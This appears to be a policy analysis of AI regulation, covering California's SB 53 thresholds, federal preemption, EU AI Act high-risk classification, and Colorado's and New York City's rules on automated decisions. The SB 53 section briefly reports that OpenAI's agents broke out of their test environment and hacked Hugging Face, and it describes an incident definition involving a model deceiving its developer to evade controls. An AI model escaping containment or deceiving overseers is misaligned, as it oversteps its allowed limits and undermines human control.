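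SB 53 adopts much of this. A developer's duties can begin when it starts training, and its framework has to cover internal use and internal governance. But the trigger still depends partly on the model, since even a company with enormous revenues has no duties if it has no model above 10^26 training operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan had considered such hybrids a sensible intermediate step, with some of the drawbacks of a pure model rule.

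### What a company test misses

One objection is that a small firm could build a dangerous model. For example, a startup might raise $2 billion, spend $1.5 billion a year on research, train a model with 3×10^26 operations and sell only $100 million worth of services. It would have the full set of duties under Ball and Ramakrishnan's draft trigger, which is spending of more than $1 billion a year. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, it would have only the lighter duties and face no fine for ignoring them. Spending seems the better test here, because a company can spend a great deal on a dangerous model before it has many customers. An advantage of revenue is that accountants already measure it.

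If the startup gets the same abilities from fewer than 10^26 operations, it has no duties in either state. California's legislators acknowledged this gap in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need more legislation.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that an entity-based rule will not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many developers, and that they have no very good answer to this problem. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and they doubt such limits would work without close international coordination. They would instead spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure. They would still keep the entity-based rule, since the leading developers would have the newest risks, but it would cover little beyond the frontier.

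Restructuring is less of a problem. A developer might split its research among several companies so that none reaches the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators have long dealt with such tricks in banking, bankruptcy and labour law. They add that the evasion would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. Both states also add up the revenues of all companies under common control, though they wouldn't count the revenue of a rich investor that helps a developer without controlling it.

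Specialised models are a more serious gap. ESM3, a protein model, took about 10^24 operations to train, roughly a hundredth of the states' threshold, and it may also not be general enough to qualify. This matters because the laws list help with biological weapons first among the catastrophic risks, and the most relevant tools may come from biology companies that neither test was designed to cover.

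Releasing an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, counts as deployment under both laws, so a large frontier developer has to publish its risk assessments no later than the release. After that, the developer can't monitor the copies or withdraw them, so the comparison with banks no longer holds and the model is more like the pill.

On a close reading, a person who modifies a copy of a frontier model has no duties either. The definition of a frontier model includes the computation from the original training, but a frontier developer is someone who has personally used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. Someone who downloads a frontier model and spends a few thousand dollars removing its safeguards has used far less than that. Criminal and civil law would still apply to whatever that person does with the model.

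### SB 53 in practice

Much of the published material predates the law. In 2025 the legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, though not all did so consistently. SB 53 lets a company meet the release-report duty with a system card, which developers often publish with a new model. Since 2026, the attorney general has been able to sue a large developer that doesn't publish the required documents or that breaks its own framework.

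The reports about incidents and internal use are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of the incident reports each year, starting on 1 January 2027. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the definitions are due by the same date.

OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California considered the incident below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

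The definitions suggest why. An incident counts if stolen parameters or loss of control lead to death or bodily injury, or if harm results from a catastrophic risk, which has thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. It can also count without any injury if the model deceives its developer to get around its controls, provided the deception increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A break-in that hurts nobody and costs a few million dollars will usually meet none of these conditions.

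The problem here was how severe an incident had to be before SB 53 required a report. A lower threshold would have helped, but changing the company or model tests would not, because SB 53 was written for developers like OpenAI. Wiener blamed Newsom's veto of SB 1047, but that bill's liability rule might not have made OpenAI pay, because it also concerned mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

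Pressure since then has been for a stronger law. In August 2026, OpenAI itself called for California to amend SB 53 and "expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A proposed Assure Act would put third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the rules to more developers (Washenko 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They defend the law as a way of gathering evidence for later policy. That aim is reasonable, but the law's reporting rule misses the year's best-known AI hack, so it gathers less evidence than it should.

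### Federal attempts to override the states

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law overriding state AI rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts so far, which have come from the executive branch. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. A White House framework in March 2026 asked Congress for a national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's law on automated decisions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission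 has the power to override state AI laws.

In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft in June that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas of risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Those areas cover most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, as well as the proposed Assure Act, though the word "new" might spare laws already in force.

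The bill would let states keep their task and conduct rules for deployers and users, along with laws that apply to everyone, but would take away much of their power to make model-based and entity-based rules. In the manager's example, a state could still regulate how her firm sifts job applications, but would have much less say over the company that trained the chatbot.

In November, Trahan proposed floor preemption, a weaker form of override in which the federal rule sets a minimum and stricter state laws survive. Democrats take control of the House in January, which makes this version more likely there. A floor is easy to apply to deadlines. For example, if Congress required incident reports within 15 days, New York could presumably keep its 72 hours. Judging which of two safety frameworks is more protective is much harder, and Congress would have to decide who makes that judgment.

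## The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act also regulates AI by task, in a separate chapter from its rules on general-purpose models. These task rules don't depend on training compute. Before selling a high-risk system, such as a program that ranks job applicants, the provider has to assess and reduce its risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. Firms that use the system have lighter duties.

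These duties haven't started yet, so there are no enforcement cases. The best guide to how regulators will apply the rule is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding but contain dozens of worked examples.

### Products and listed uses

Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The first covers systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the existing EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. These systems are high-risk if an outside body must assess the product before it goes on sale.

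Legislators narrowed the meaning of "safety component" in July 2026 through a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient doesn't count unless its failure would be dangerous. In a lift, software that shortens waiting times would probably not count, but software that stops the doors closing on a passenger would. A provider can't avoid the failure test by describing the component as something else.

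The amendments also took most machinery out of this route. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), legislators moved the EU's machinery law to a part of Annex I where few of the AI Act's duties apply. If an industrial robot uses AI to slow down when a worker comes near, the AI clearly serves a safety function, but the robot's maker will deal mainly with machinery rules.

The other route, which matters more for the manager's chatbot, is a list of uses in Annex III. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes.

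The list covers only specific uses within each area. It includes systems that score a person's creditworthiness, but not those that score a company from its accounts. A border gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo is not on the list unless it also checks the face against a police database.

The list is closed, so a regulator can't treat a use as high-risk merely because it seems dangerous. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add or remove uses through secondary legislation if certain conditions are met. The closed list makes the rule more predictable than the Texas bill, but a harmful new use triggers no duties under Annex III until the Commission adds it.

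As with the manager's CV question, a system stays on the list even if a human makes the final choice. The European Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change what the system is for, and high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway.

### Four exceptions

Some software in a listed area does nothing risky. A university might use AI to sort applications by the degree applied for, which nobody needs an elaborate safety process to do. Article 6(3) therefore exempts a system on the Annex III list if its provider intends it for one of four things:

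- a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished, such as polishing a text
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- a task that prepares for an assessment, such as indexing files

All four exceptions are for systems that don't materially influence the decision. A system needs to meet only one, and the European Commission would not also ask the provider to show that the remaining risk is small. But the Commission wants each read narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. For example, a system that checks a finished decision and proposes a substantially different one isn't "improving" it. A system that gives an official the relevant legislation is preparing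 for an assessment, but one that recommends how to decide the case is taking part in it.

The provider decides whether an exception applies. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn that providers who choose how to measure their own risk may practise "risk hacking", adjusting the measurement until the system falls into a lower category. They treat the four conditions as signs that a system poses no significant risk, and note that the Act gives no general criteria. The Commission's reading leaves less room for this, because a provider has to show that its system meets one of the four conditions, and arguing that the probability of harm is low wouldn't help.

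A provider might also try to split a risky system into harmless parts. Suppose a recruitment product has one module that extracts skills from CVs, another that matches them to a vacancy and a third that books interviews. The first and third might be exempt on their own. But if the modules together influence who gets a job, the Commission would assess the product as a whole. It would do the same for a group of AI agents whose linked actions serve a listed purpose. A module can keep its exemption if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed into the judgement of an individual case.

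None of the exceptions applies if the system profiles people. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or finances. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, but using those facts to predict how well they will work is.

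The exceptions don't cover profiling because they are meant for systems that leave the judgement to a person, and a system that profiles someone has already made a judgement about them. An official who receives a file marked "unreliable", for example, begins with the system's judgement of that person.

### Sorting CVs and ranking them

Recruitment shows how fine these distinctions are. The European Commission puts tools that look much alike on opposite sides of the line:

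| Not high-risk | High-risk | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Organises details from CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Ranks CVs or scores how well they fit the job | Evaluates the applicant |
| Writes a job description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter supplies | Chooses the qualifications itself | Influences who can succeed |
| Confirms with a bar association that an applicant is a member | Combines records and online activity into a risk score | Profiles the applicant |
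| Checks anonymised past hiring decisions for bias | Looks for unusual decisions while evaluating individual recruiters | Profiles the recruiter |
| Places a job advert on a website because of the site's subject | Uses people's browsing and background to choose who sees the advert | Affects who learns of the vacancy |

Contextual adverts are outside Annex III, while the other systems in the left-hand column are on the list but exempt. Converting a CV to another file format or sorting degrees into standard categories is exempt, like the searchable database, because it describes the applicants without giving any of them an advantage. The Commission itself has trouble with the categories, since it calls the CV database a narrow procedural task but cites the exception for preparatory tasks.

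Ranking CVs doesn't qualify for an exception to high-risk status. The ranking influences who gets an interview, so it is more than a preparatory or procedural step. It also evaluates how well each person would do the job, which is almost certainly profiling, and profiling alone rules out any exception.

EU legislators explicitly included targeted job adverts in their list, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan treated the coverage of job adverts as a sign that the Texas bill was badly drafted. The heavier EU duties would fall on whoever provides the targeting system, which will often be the platform. That is easier to defend than making every small employer write an assessment, since the platform knows how its algorithm chooses an audience.

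The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for companies that sell software to businesses, thinks the Commission misclassifies some uses. In its response to the draft, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), BSA argues that an AI tool that checks whether applicants have the required experience performs a narrow procedural task, as long as a recruiter sets the requirement and reviews the result. The Commission, by contrast, lists as high-risk a tool that searches for people who match a recruiter's criteria and draws up a shortlist.

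The Commission has the better argument here. Somebody has to decide whether part-time work, or a similar job in another industry, counts towards "five years of relevant experience", so the test is less mechanical than it sounds. If the AI decides that, and the recruiter reviews only the people who passed, the recruiter never sees the mistakes that matter most, which are the qualified applicants it rejected.

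BSA's complaint about searches is stronger. BSA worries that an employer using AI to look for candidates across a whole professional network would have to disclose this to everyone on the network, including people who never applied.

### What the provider intends

When the manager asks her chatbot whether an applicant deserves an interview, she is using it to evaluate a candidate. Asking it only to copy the CV into the firm's template would be a procedural task. But the Act gives the high-risk label to systems, and the provider must decide whether it applies before the system goes on the market, long before the manager uses it.

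The provider decides whether a system is high-risk under Annex III according to its intended purpose, as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is by definition outside the intended purpose, so a provider may foresee a use without intending it. If no listed use is part of the intended purpose, the European Commission accepts that the system can't be high-risk under Annex III.

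The provider of a general-purpose chatbot could therefore try not mentioning recruitment or any other use on the list. The chatbot would still be just as good at judging CVs, and customers would soon discover this.

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft is meant to prevent this. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost everything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where its capabilities make them feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's advertising or examples promote it. The provider has to state the limits on use clearly and concretely in all its materials.

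Suppose four companies sell similar chatbots:

- Alder advertises its chatbot "for any task at work" and mentions no limits. The chatbot is high-risk.
- Birch forbids recruitment in its terms of service, but its website shows a manager using the chatbot to shortlist applicants. This chatbot is high-risk too.
- Cedar rules out recruitment and every other listed use in its terms, manual and advertising, and never suggests otherwise. Its chatbot is not high-risk.
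- Damson forbids the listed uses in its terms but advertises a "general assistant", with no examples.

Damson's position is unclear. It hasn't stated its limits in all its materials, which counts against it. The Commission says promoting a forbidden use would make a disclaimer worthless, but Damson hasn't done that. Many real providers are probably in Damson's position. BSA has asked the Commission for examples of when limits in contracts and documentation are enough.

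### The dispute over paragraph 12

BSA wants the Commission to revise this paragraph and two related ones, which it says "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose systems. It argues that a provider that sells a chatbot as a general tool, and says it did not design the chatbot for hiring, has not made a high-risk system, and that a customer who uses the chatbot for hiring has changed its purpose. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that makes such a change can take on the provider's duties. BSA thinks the company should, because the original provider often can't see or control what its customers do. Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that other business groups also warned that the draft would cover too many systems.

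The wording of the Act gives this objection some support. Its definition of intended purpose refers to what the provider specifies, and it is a stretch to say that a company specified a use by failing to mention it. Paragraph 12 also relies partly on what is foreseeable, though foreseeability is supposed to be the mark of misuse. When legislators banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, in the 2026 amendments, they wrote that the ban covers foreseeable as well as intended results, but they did not add the same wording to Article 6.

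Paragraph 12 may also cover too much. The high-risk label applies to the whole system, so if Alder's chatbot is high-risk because it can judge CVs, it remains high-risk when the manager uses it to write to a supplier. Read literally, the paragraph would give her firm a deployer's duties even for that letter. The rule was supposed to depend on the task, but it would depend on the product and, in practice, on the abilities of the model inside it.

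One argument for the paragraph is that if the high-risk label depended only on the uses a provider chose to mention, a company could avoid it through vague advertising, which is normal for general-purpose products. "For any task at work" also ordinarily includes recruitment, and a company that earns money from this promise can reasonably be held to it.

BSA's proposal would also be hard on small customers. The manager's firm can't inspect the chatbot's training data or write its technical documentation. If the firm became the provider because she pasted in a CV, it would have duties it couldn't perform. The company that built the chatbot could perform at least some of them.

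A provider that doesn't want the label can simply exclude the listed uses, as Cedar does. This makes paragraph 12 less burdensome than BSA suggests, but also less useful. It covers only what the provider writes, so a chatbot that ranks applicants whenever a customer asks could still escape the label if all the documents prohibit this. The Commission might do better to also consider whether the provider enforces its exclusions, for example by having the chatbot decline to rank people for jobs. Providers that run the model on their own servers can do this without reading each customer's contract.

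The 2026 amendments strengthen the incentive to write a disclaimer. When a customer takes over a provider's duties, the original provider normally has to cooperate and hand over technical information. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, a provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. A clear exclusion can therefore free Cedar both from the high-risk label and from having to help a customer who takes on that label. The manager could be worse off with Cedar's chatbot than with Alder's unless she reads and follows the exclusion.

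Paragraph 12 is not yet settled. The Commission was supposed to publish its guidelines by 2 February 2026 but published a draft on 19 May, and there is no formal timetable for adopting a final version, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. The consultation closed on 23 July. In September, the Commission's help page for companies, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still described the guidelines as a draft.

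### How reliably can anyone classify a system?

A task rule works only if people can tell which tasks it covers. In 2023, while the Act was still a proposal, the German organisation appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems that companies used in departments such as human resources, accounting and customer service. It judged 18 percent of them high-risk and 42 percent low-risk, and could not decide about the other 40 percent. The share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18 to 58 percent. Legislators have since settled the text and the Commission has added its examples, so the uncertainty should be smaller now, but nobody seems to have repeated the exercise on a similar sample.

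In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 339 short descriptions of AI systems: 70 prohibited, 86 high-risk, 84 limited-risk and 99 minimal-risk. Limited-risk systems are those with duties such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI. The researchers then asked a smaller language model, which could look up relevant articles of the Act, to assign each description to one of the four categories.

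They scored each category with the F1 measure, which combines two things. Precision is the share of the tool's "high-risk" answers, say, that are correct. Recall is the share of the truly high-risk systems that it finds. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The tool found about 76 of the 86 high-risk systems, with a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.88, which gives an F1 score of 0.85. It scored 0.87 on prohibited systems, 0.65 on limited-risk ones and 0.45 on minimal-risk ones. It recognised fewer than a third of the minimal-risk systems and put most of the rest in the limited-risk category.

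Confusing the two lowest categories matters little here, since neither has high-risk duties. Missing ten high-risk systems out of 86 is more serious. But these figures are a weak guide to real classification. A language model wrote both the descriptions and the correct answers, and lawyers did not validate them. Each description also stated the system's intended use in a sentence or two, whereas the dispute over paragraph 12 is about companies that don't state it clearly.

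Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, had experts write 110 questions on the Act, each with a list of points a correct answer had to contain. They tested eight AI assistants, five built for this kind of work and three general-purpose. A language model marked every answer three times. In the simpler of two test settings, the share of answers that contained every required point ranged from 63 to 90 percent across the assistants. The general-purpose GPT-5.5 with web search scored 89 percent, higher than three of the five specialised products.

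The two questions the assistants failed most often were both about the Article 6(3) exceptions. The first was whether a system that structures or deduplicates information for an Annex III use is high-risk, and the second was whether a system that detects decision-making patterns is. The experts wanted a clear "no", but most assistants answered "not necessarily". The marker failed them in 45 of 48 judgements on the first question and 43 of 48 on the second.

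The assistants seem to have been right. The Act treats a system that structures information as high-risk if it also profiles people, and the Commission would treat it as high-risk if it were part of a larger system that influences decisions. Virgolin and colleagues concede that these failures may partly reflect the annotator's preference for a decisive answer. Their result is still useful, but more as evidence that the rule is hard to apply than as evidence about the assistants. Specialists wrote an answer key that left out the profiling exception, so a small software company applying Article 6(3) for the first time could easily miss it too.

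Another question in the test separates the model rule from the task rule. A company uses a language model trained above the EU's compute threshold to check whether customers' payment confirmations have arrived by email, and asks whether it has to keep logs. The experts say this is clearly not high-risk. Checking for payments isn't on the list, however powerful the model is. The assistants failed 30 of 48 judgements on this question, typically by hedging. Hedging makes some sense under paragraph 12, because everything else the provider advertises could make the system high-risk.

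### Registering the exempted systems

A provider that relies on one of the four exceptions must explain in writing, before the system goes on the market, which exception applies and why the system doesn't profile anyone. It must also register the system in a public EU database. Otherwise, the high-risk duties don't apply to the provider or to the firms that use the system.

The Commission tried and failed to abolish this registration in the 2026 amendments, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Providers still have to register but can give less information. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomes the outcome in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) but argues that the less detailed entries will make it harder for human rights organisations to keep track of AI systems across the EU.

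EDRi is right to be concerned about the database, because outsiders have few other ways to learn that a provider has exempted itself. National authorities can demand the written assessment, order a provider to comply and fine providers that misclassify a system to get around the rules, but they first need a reason to investigate. The European Commission also encourages firms to check the database before buying a system.

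The database has a larger gap, however. It covers exempt systems on the Annex III list, but a provider that concludes its system isn't on the list at all, as Cedar would for its chatbot, has nothing to register. There may therefore be no public record of how providers classified the general-purpose products at the centre of the paragraph 12 dispute.

### Why the duties start late

The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026 and those for products a year later. The amendments moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union said that the technical standards on how providers should comply were late, and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies the rules need. These reasons are credible, because firms would otherwise have had to comply without knowing what regulators would accept. Even the guidelines on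 which systems count as high-risk were more than three months late.

The delay also enlarges the group of systems that may never have to comply. According to Orrick, these duties apply to an Annex III system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards. A company could start selling a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years without complying. Vendors update AI products often, so many will probably lose this exemption, but it gives them a reason to keep changes small. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified.

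## Colorado's and New York City's rules on automated decisions

Colorado was the first US state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI, which it modelled on the EU's. Governor Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) in May 2024. Legislators postponed it once and then repealed it in May 2026, before any of its duties took effect. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions from 1 January 2027.

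Colorado therefore has no enforcement record under either law. New York City's much narrower rule on hiring tools has been in force since 2023, and researchers and auditors have checked how employers responded.

### How Colorado came to repeal its law

In his signing statement, quoted in part in xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Governor Jared Polis objected that laws against discrimination generally target intentional conduct, while the Colorado act regulated results "regardless of intent". He was only partly right, because federal employment law has covered some unintentional effects since the Supreme Court decided Griggs v. Duke Power in 1971, and the Colorado act concerned only treatment or effects that were already unlawful.

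Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have enforced the act, called it "really problematic" in August 2025. That month legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026. A working group that Polis had convened published a draft replacement in March 2026. On 9 April Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued to block the original act. The Justice Department moved to join the suit on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Polis signed the new act on 14 May, two weeks after legislators introduced it. The working group published its draft before xAI sued, so the lawsuit probably hurried the repeal but didn't cause it.

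### The two acts compared

Both acts cover decisions about jobs, education, lending, insurance, housing, health care and essential government services. The 2026 act drops legal services and narrows housing to renting or buying a home. Otherwise the main changes are these:

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| What it regulates | "High-risk" AI systems | Any technology that computes an output from personal data, if somebody uses it to "materially influence" a listed decision |
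| Link to the decision | The output helps in making the decision and could alter the outcome | The output is more than a minimal factor and does affect the outcome |
| Prevention | Reasonable care against discrimination; for deployers, a risk programme and yearly impact assessments | None |
| Notice beforehand | Directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Principal reasons, correction of data, appeal to a human if technically feasible | Description of the decision and the tool's role, correction of data, human review if commercially reasonable |
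| Discovered discrimination | Report to the attorney general within 90 days | No duty to report |

Lawyers disagree about whether Colorado's new law makes the required link between an automated system and a decision easier or harder to meet. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that the threshold may have fallen, because a factor can be more than minimal without being "substantial". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) calls the new law's scope significantly narrower.

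Goodwin's comparison works for the labels but less well for the definitions. Under the 2024 act, a "substantial factor" was anything from an AI system that assisted a decision and was capable of altering it. xAI complained, reasonably, that this left the word "substantial" with no meaning. The 2026 act requires an actual effect on the outcome. Suppose an employer has already decided to reject a driver who has no licence, then asks a chatbot, which also recommends rejection. The chatbot's answer could have altered the outcome but didn't, so the old test might have covered it and the new one probably doesn't. But only the employer knows whether the decision came before the chatbot's answer.

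The new act is also wider because it isn't limited to AI, has no exemption for small organisations, and no longer exempts banks that follow equivalent federal guidance. But it excludes advertising, so an employer who uses an algorithm to choose who sees a vacancy has no duties under it, whereas the EU lists targeted job adverts as high-risk.

### From the system to the decision

The 2024 act already included notice, explanation and appeal, though these are often described as the new act's approach. Legislators removed the requirement that firms look for discrimination before anyone had complained. The remaining duties apply to a particular decision about a particular person, and most fall on the deployer.

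Suppose the manager's firm were in Denver with 20 employees. The 2024 act excused deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the risk programme and the impact assessment, but only if they used the system as its developer intended. If the chatbot's terms ruled out hiring decisions, the firm would have lost the exemption and had to complete a yearly impact assessment because the manager sometimes pasted in a CV. This supports the complaint that the law required too much of ordinary businesses.

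If the 2026 act covers her chatbot, the firm must put a notice near its job adverts. If the chatbot's opinion contributes to a rejection, the firm must write to the applicant within 30 days, describing the decision and the part the tool played. The applicant can then ask for the name of the tool and the kinds of data it used, correct factual errors, and request a review by a person. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply default to the tool's output. The act doesn't require the reviewer to be someone new, so in a small firm it may well be the manager again.

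The applicant also gets less explanation than before. The 2024 act required the deployer to give the "principal reason or reasons" for an adverse decision. Under the 2026 text, a letter saying that the firm rejected the application and that a chatbot rated the CV might be enough, unless the attorney general's rules require more.

The bigger loss is the 2024 act's requirement that deployers check their tools for discrimination, which usually shows up only across many decisions. A rejected applicant sees one outcome, which may look reasonable. Finding out whether a tool marks down women requires comparing rejection rates across hundreds of applicants. Goodwin expects firms to keep testing their tools anyway, because they may need the results to defend themselves in discrimination cases. But that incentive depends on applicants bringing such cases, and most would have little evidence.

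### Who answers for a discriminatory tool

Colorado's 2024 act gave developers and deployers separate duties of care. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, which didn't make developers and deployers jointly liable for each other's failures or specify how to divide the blame.

Colorado's 2026 act requires courts to allocate fault between a tool's developer and its deployer, according to their relative responsibility, when somebody sues under the state's existing discrimination laws over a decision the tool materially influenced. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer had intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. Goodwin reads the act as ruling out joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the whole sum from either party. However, the text only avoids creating such liability beyond what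 existing law permits.

The two parties also generally cannot shift this responsibility by contract. A clause in which a small employer promises to cover the developer's discrimination damages is void, which protects customers who have no power to negotiate. This protection does not apply if the employer used the tool for something the developer never intended and the developer had supplied the required documentation.

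These rules make the developer's description of its product very important, as the EU's "intended purpose" does. Colorado's two acts treat chatbots differently. The 2024 act exempted a chatbot whose use policy banned discriminatory or harmful content, but the exemption ended as soon as the chatbot became a substantial factor in a listed decision, regardless of its policy. The 2026 act excludes a consumer chatbot if its use policy bans such decisions and it isn't marketed, configured "or intended by a person" for them.

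Those last words could decide the manager's case. If "a person" means only the seller, a disclaimer takes the chatbot outside the act, and the firm that used it for hiring owes the applicant nothing under the act. If "a person" includes the manager, the act covers the chatbot because she intended to use it for hiring. The second reading seems better, because legislators wrote "by the developer" in the liability clauses when they meant the developer alone. But neither a court nor the attorney general has settled the question.

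xAI's products show how much could turn on this. Its consumer terms forbid using Grok for high-stakes automated decisions about jobs, credit or housing. Its enterprise terms contain no such express ban, and xAI told the court that it was gaining customers who would use Grok to help with decisions on lending, insurance and housing. The same underlying model could therefore be outside the 2026 act in one product and inside it in the other.

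### xAI's lawsuit

xAI argued that Grok was high-risk under the 2024 act simply because people used it to screen CVs and process mortgages. Its most far-reaching claim concerns free speech. A model can discuss protein folding or computer code without triggering the act, xAI argued, but the developer acquires a duty once the same model comments on job applicants. On this view the law discriminates by subject matter, which the First Amendment makes very hard to justify.

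If a court accepted that argument, nearly any task rule for language models would be legally vulnerable in the United States, because task rules work by distinguishing between subjects. The argument is weak against rules for employers. In Rumsfeld v. FAIR (2006), the Supreme Court observed that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only" without being a regulation of speech. The argument is stronger against duties on developers, who aren't hiring anyone and whose product consists of words.

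xAI also claimed that compliance would force it to redesign Grok. The act's text suggests otherwise. A developer that produced the required documentation and disclosures enjoyed a presumption that it had taken reasonable care, and the duty covered only intended and contracted uses. Still, the documentation had to describe what the developer had done to reduce discrimination, and a developer that had done nothing would have been in an awkward position.

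xAI also claimed that the act was vague, regulated business outside Colorado, and violated equal protection by exempting efforts to increase diversity. The Justice Department also made the equal protection argument, and objected to making firms prevent unintentional effects on protected groups. The 2026 act has neither that duty nor the exemption, so most of this challenge no longer applies. The act still requires notices, which xAI could challenge as compelled speech.

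On 27 April, in xAI's pending case, the court barred the attorney general from enforcing the 2024 act, or any replacement from the same session, for violations that occur earlier than 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine took the deadline for that request to be 11 June, but the order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) sets it at 28 days after the "final adoption of rulemaking", which seems to mean the attorney general's rules for the new act. If so, the new act could take effect in January with nobody able to enforce it for some time.

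### The fight over the new rules

Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, reports that the August draft extended duties to "midstream developers" and proposed detailed standards for material influence and human review.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* warned that the draft could take in ordinary business activity and that its definitions were broader than California's. California's rules, which also start on 1 January, are indeed narrower. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, they apply only when a tool substantially replaces human decision-making, so an employer can avoid them by having a competent person weigh the output and make the decision. Colorado also covers tools that only guide or assist. Colorado's approach seems better here, since a person who sees a ranking before reading any CVs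 may be influenced by it without noticing.

After a revised draft in October, the Chamber's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked for at least twelve months to comply. The attorney general's office had offered only a non-binding promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The request is reasonable because firms may see the final rules only weeks before they apply.

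By contrast, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay urged the state to strengthen the rules. These consumer groups also have reason to worry about enforcement. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 the office must usually give a firm 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. Legislators budgeted $46,190 for the work in the first year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one full-time employee.

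### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool passes 30 percent of women and 50 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, though publishing it would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue.

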